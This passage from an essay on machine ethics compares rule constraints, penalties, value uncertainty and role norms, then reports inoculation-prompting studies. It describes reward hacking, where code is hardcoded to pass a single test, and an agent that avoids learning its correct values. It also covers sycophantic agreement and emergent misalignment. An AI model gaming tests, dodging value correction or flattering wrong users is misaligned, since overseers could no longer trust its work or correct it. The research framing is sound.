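Here C is the set of policies that break none of the rules, and the other symbols have their earlier meanings. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein propose a similar design, in which a system optimises its task while following an ethical framework.

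The alternative is to penalize every breach. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a utility function can express an ethics of rules if it scores each history by the number and seriousness of the rules the agent breaks. But a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, as it could with the penalty for breaking promises. A taxi that loses 1,000 points for a lie will still lie to save 126 fares worth 8 points each, whereas a constraint would forbid the lie.

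Hibbard has a good reason to prefer penalties, because an agent may find that every available action breaks some rule. Suppose a taxi must never hit anyone and never cross a solid white line. A child runs out in front of it, and the only free space is across the line. No policy satisfies both rules, so C is empty and the formula gives no answer. With penalties, the taxi can cross the line because hitting the child carries a larger penalty.

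Ranking the rules would also solve this problem. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give each value its own reward function and rank the values. The agent first finds the policies that do best on the highest value, then uses the next value to choose among them. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single number because it allows for several kinds of moral reason.

But they object that the ranking of values never changes. In the drowning-child example, helping matters more than keeping a promise. Suppose, though, that a taxi has promised to take a surgeon to an emergency operation and passes someone with a twisted ankle who wants a lift. If helping the injured always ranks above keeping promises, the taxi abandons the surgeon. A designer could write more detailed values, but she would be adjusting them to fit moral judgements she had already made.

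Knoks and Slavkovik also question one of the values on the list, "achievement", which stands for the agent's own objective. If achievement comes last, the agent chooses the most rational of the moral policies. If it ranks above some moral value, the agent will sometimes sacrifice that value to complete its task.

In all these versions, the moral standard is whatever someone wrote in the list. A rule may override any score in the machine's decisions, but that doesn't show that the rule is good.

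### Uncertainty about the correct objective

Russell's alternative to a fixed objective is a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences without being certain what they are. The moral standard, if there is one, is outside the machine, which has to keep learning about it. This makes the designer's mistakes easier to correct than they would be with a fixed objective.

Burning Room, a second example from Abel and colleagues, suggests that the hidden "true" ethical function in Cake or Death is no deeper a standard than preferences. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot can take a short route through the fire, which may destroy the robot, or a longer one that gives the object time to burn. It can also ask what is moral, but the answer reveals only whether the person values the robot or the object more. If the object is a beloved pet and the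 owner cares more about the robot, the robot learns to take the longer route and risk the pet's life, and the model has no way to count this as a moral mistake.

The blog post *Cake, or death!*, which sets out the original puzzle, is more explicit. It writes C(u) for the claim that a utility function u is correct, and explains that correctness is relative to the designer's chosen system for learning values. If that system treats the programmer's answer as final, "correct" means "what the programmer says", and the agent's "ought" refers to what she said. The post adds that some moral realists, who think moral facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, would want to drop C and ask directly about the probability of u.

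The post also shows that an uncertain agent may prefer not to learn which values are correct. A naive agent judges its future actions by its present mixture of values, which gives a cake 0.5 points and three deaths 1.5. If it asks, it expects to bake a cake half the time and kill three people half the time, for an average of (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people for 1.5 points, so it prefers not to ask.

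A less naive agent can go wrong in another way. Suppose it predicts that the programmer will answer "cake", but its values will change only when it hears the answer. Asking would leave it with a cake worth 1, so it keeps quiet and kills for 1.5. The proposed remedy is that no action should change the agent's *expected* probability that a utility function is correct:

E[ p(C(u) | a) ] = p(C(u)), for every action a and every utility function u.

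An agent that meets this condition can still learn from an answer, but it can't steer itself towards values that are easier to satisfy. This is a sensible requirement for any learner, whether it is learning about ethics or the weather.

A better agent would also doubt its companion. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in a million that killing is ethical, and that the companion answers wrongly once in a thousand times. If the companion says "death", Bayes' rule gives

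(0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001.

The agent remains about 99.9 per cent sure that killing isn't the ethical choice, and bakes the cake. Most people would react to such an answer the same way. But the agent is right only because someone who already knew that killing people is wrong gave it a sensible starting probability.

Designers could instead let the agent divide its confidence among several moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* considers adding up the theories' rewards, each weighted by the agent's confidence in it. If the agent has 60 per cent confidence in a theory that gives a kind lie +2 and 40 per cent in one that gives it −3, the total is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so the lie is neutral. But as with the two tenants' utilities, multiplying one theory's numbers by ten would change the total without changing how that theory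 ranks actions. The paper notes that it is often unclear how to put different theories on a shared scale, so here too somebody has to choose one.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should meet the standards that suit its social role, rather than aim to satisfy people's preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. In their view, people's preferences change, conflict and sometimes leave options unranked, and they come from values and reasons that matter more.

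Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this but describe it differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model on their judgements. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. A rater might laugh at a cruel joke and still mark it as harmful. Raters are judging whether an answer is good of its kind, as someone might judge whether a toaster is a good toaster.

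On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person decide instead of pretending one is clearly better. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may talk an angry user out of harming someone, and refuse if the user asks it to do the harm.

An assistant can be good in its role and still serve a terrible purpose, just as a thumbscrew can be good of its kind. One that excels at helping a torturer is no better for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that the person giving the orders doesn't set the norms of the role. On this view, everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate the norms, which get their force from fair and impartial agreement.

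This changes which opinions count. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. If the aim is to please users, the majority settles the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, because they have a claim that users' enjoyment doesn't override. Similarly, when developers collect judgements about harmful language, they might give more weight to those of the people it would hurt, who often know more about the harm.

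Of the three designs, this one gives the best reason to respect the machine's standard, because people who have fairly agreed to a rule usually have some reason to keep it. But the agreement's fairness matters. Suppose a taxi company, its passengers and the city agree that taxis may pass within half a metre of cyclists, and nobody consults any cyclists. Even if the taxis meet the agreed standard perfectly, the cyclists can still complain that the agreement was unfair, and their complaint relies on a standard of fairness that the agreement didn't create.

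Actual agreement may be impossible, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow norms that people *would* agree to. The authority of these norms is less obvious. If a woman would have sold her bicycle for £100 but hasn't, nobody may take it and leave the money. Hypothetical agreement may still be good evidence that a norm is reasonable, but then the norm's authority comes from the reasons that would lead people to agree.

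### Training a model to cheat on request

So far, the agent has pursued the standard its designer chose. A trained model can learn to pursue a different one, because training strengthens whatever behaviour the developer's examples or scores favour, including reward hacking. For instance, a developer might ask for a function that sorts any list but test it only on the list 3, 1, 2. A model can pass the test with a function that always returns 1, 2, 3.

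In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from examples of this kind of cheating. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a fairly small language model, on programming problems with solutions that all used the cheat. The solutions were the same in both versions of the training, but the ordinary prompt contained only the problem, while the inoculated prompt also included a request for the cheat, such as an instruction to write code that passed the given test and failed on other inputs.

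Wichers and colleagues then removed the request and gave the models new problems. They counted a solution as correct if it passed the test in the prompt and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passed only the test in the prompt. Models that had seen the request during training cheated less and produced more correct solutions than models that hadn't. With two of the four requests, the model did better than before training, although every example it had learned from was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the content of the request mattered.

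The request may change what the model has to learn. Without it, the model can match the examples only by becoming more inclined to cheat on programming problems in general, whereas with it the model can learn to cheat when someone asks. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offers a similar explanation, in which the request reduces the pressure on the model to show the behaviour everywhere.

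This matters because a model that learns to give bad medical advice may also begin to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers, though very rarely. The technique also had odd side effects. For example, inoculating a model against answering in Spanish changed how much it learned to write in capital letters, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

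The request also has to produce the behaviour it asks for. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the requests to cheat had any effect on the untrained Qwen model, so this test couldn't identify which ones would protect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to draw out bad medical advice and similar behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Of ten rewordings, the best told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

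These experiments show that a model's habits depend on more than which answers the training favours. The same cheating solution can teach a model to cheat generally or to cheat on request, depending on the words that come before it. A developer can't tell which habit a model has learned by looking only at how well it matches its training examples.

Wichers and colleagues trained their models to imitate written examples, not to seek rewards by trial and error, so training never forced a choice between an honest solution and a higher score. They left the reward-seeking version for future work. Their results therefore don't show that the model cheats less because it has learned that cheating is wrong unless someone permits it. That explanation would make the model like a child who lies in a play because the script says so, and doesn't become a liar.

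The effect of the requests' wording is further evidence against the moral reading. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to praise users who had solved a maths problem correctly, which also made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this unwanted agreement, but "respond as if" worked much less well. The choice of verb should make little difference to an agent that understood when agreement was appropriate.

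The technique also works on behaviour that isn't morally wrong, such as overrating a restaurant because a review mentions its ambience. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using examples in which every review that mentioned the ambience was favourable. The model learned to give such reviews high ratings even when the customers had hated the restaurant. When the researchers instructed the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience, it relied much less on this shortcut in later tests. This setting had the 0.90 correlation, the strongest of all.
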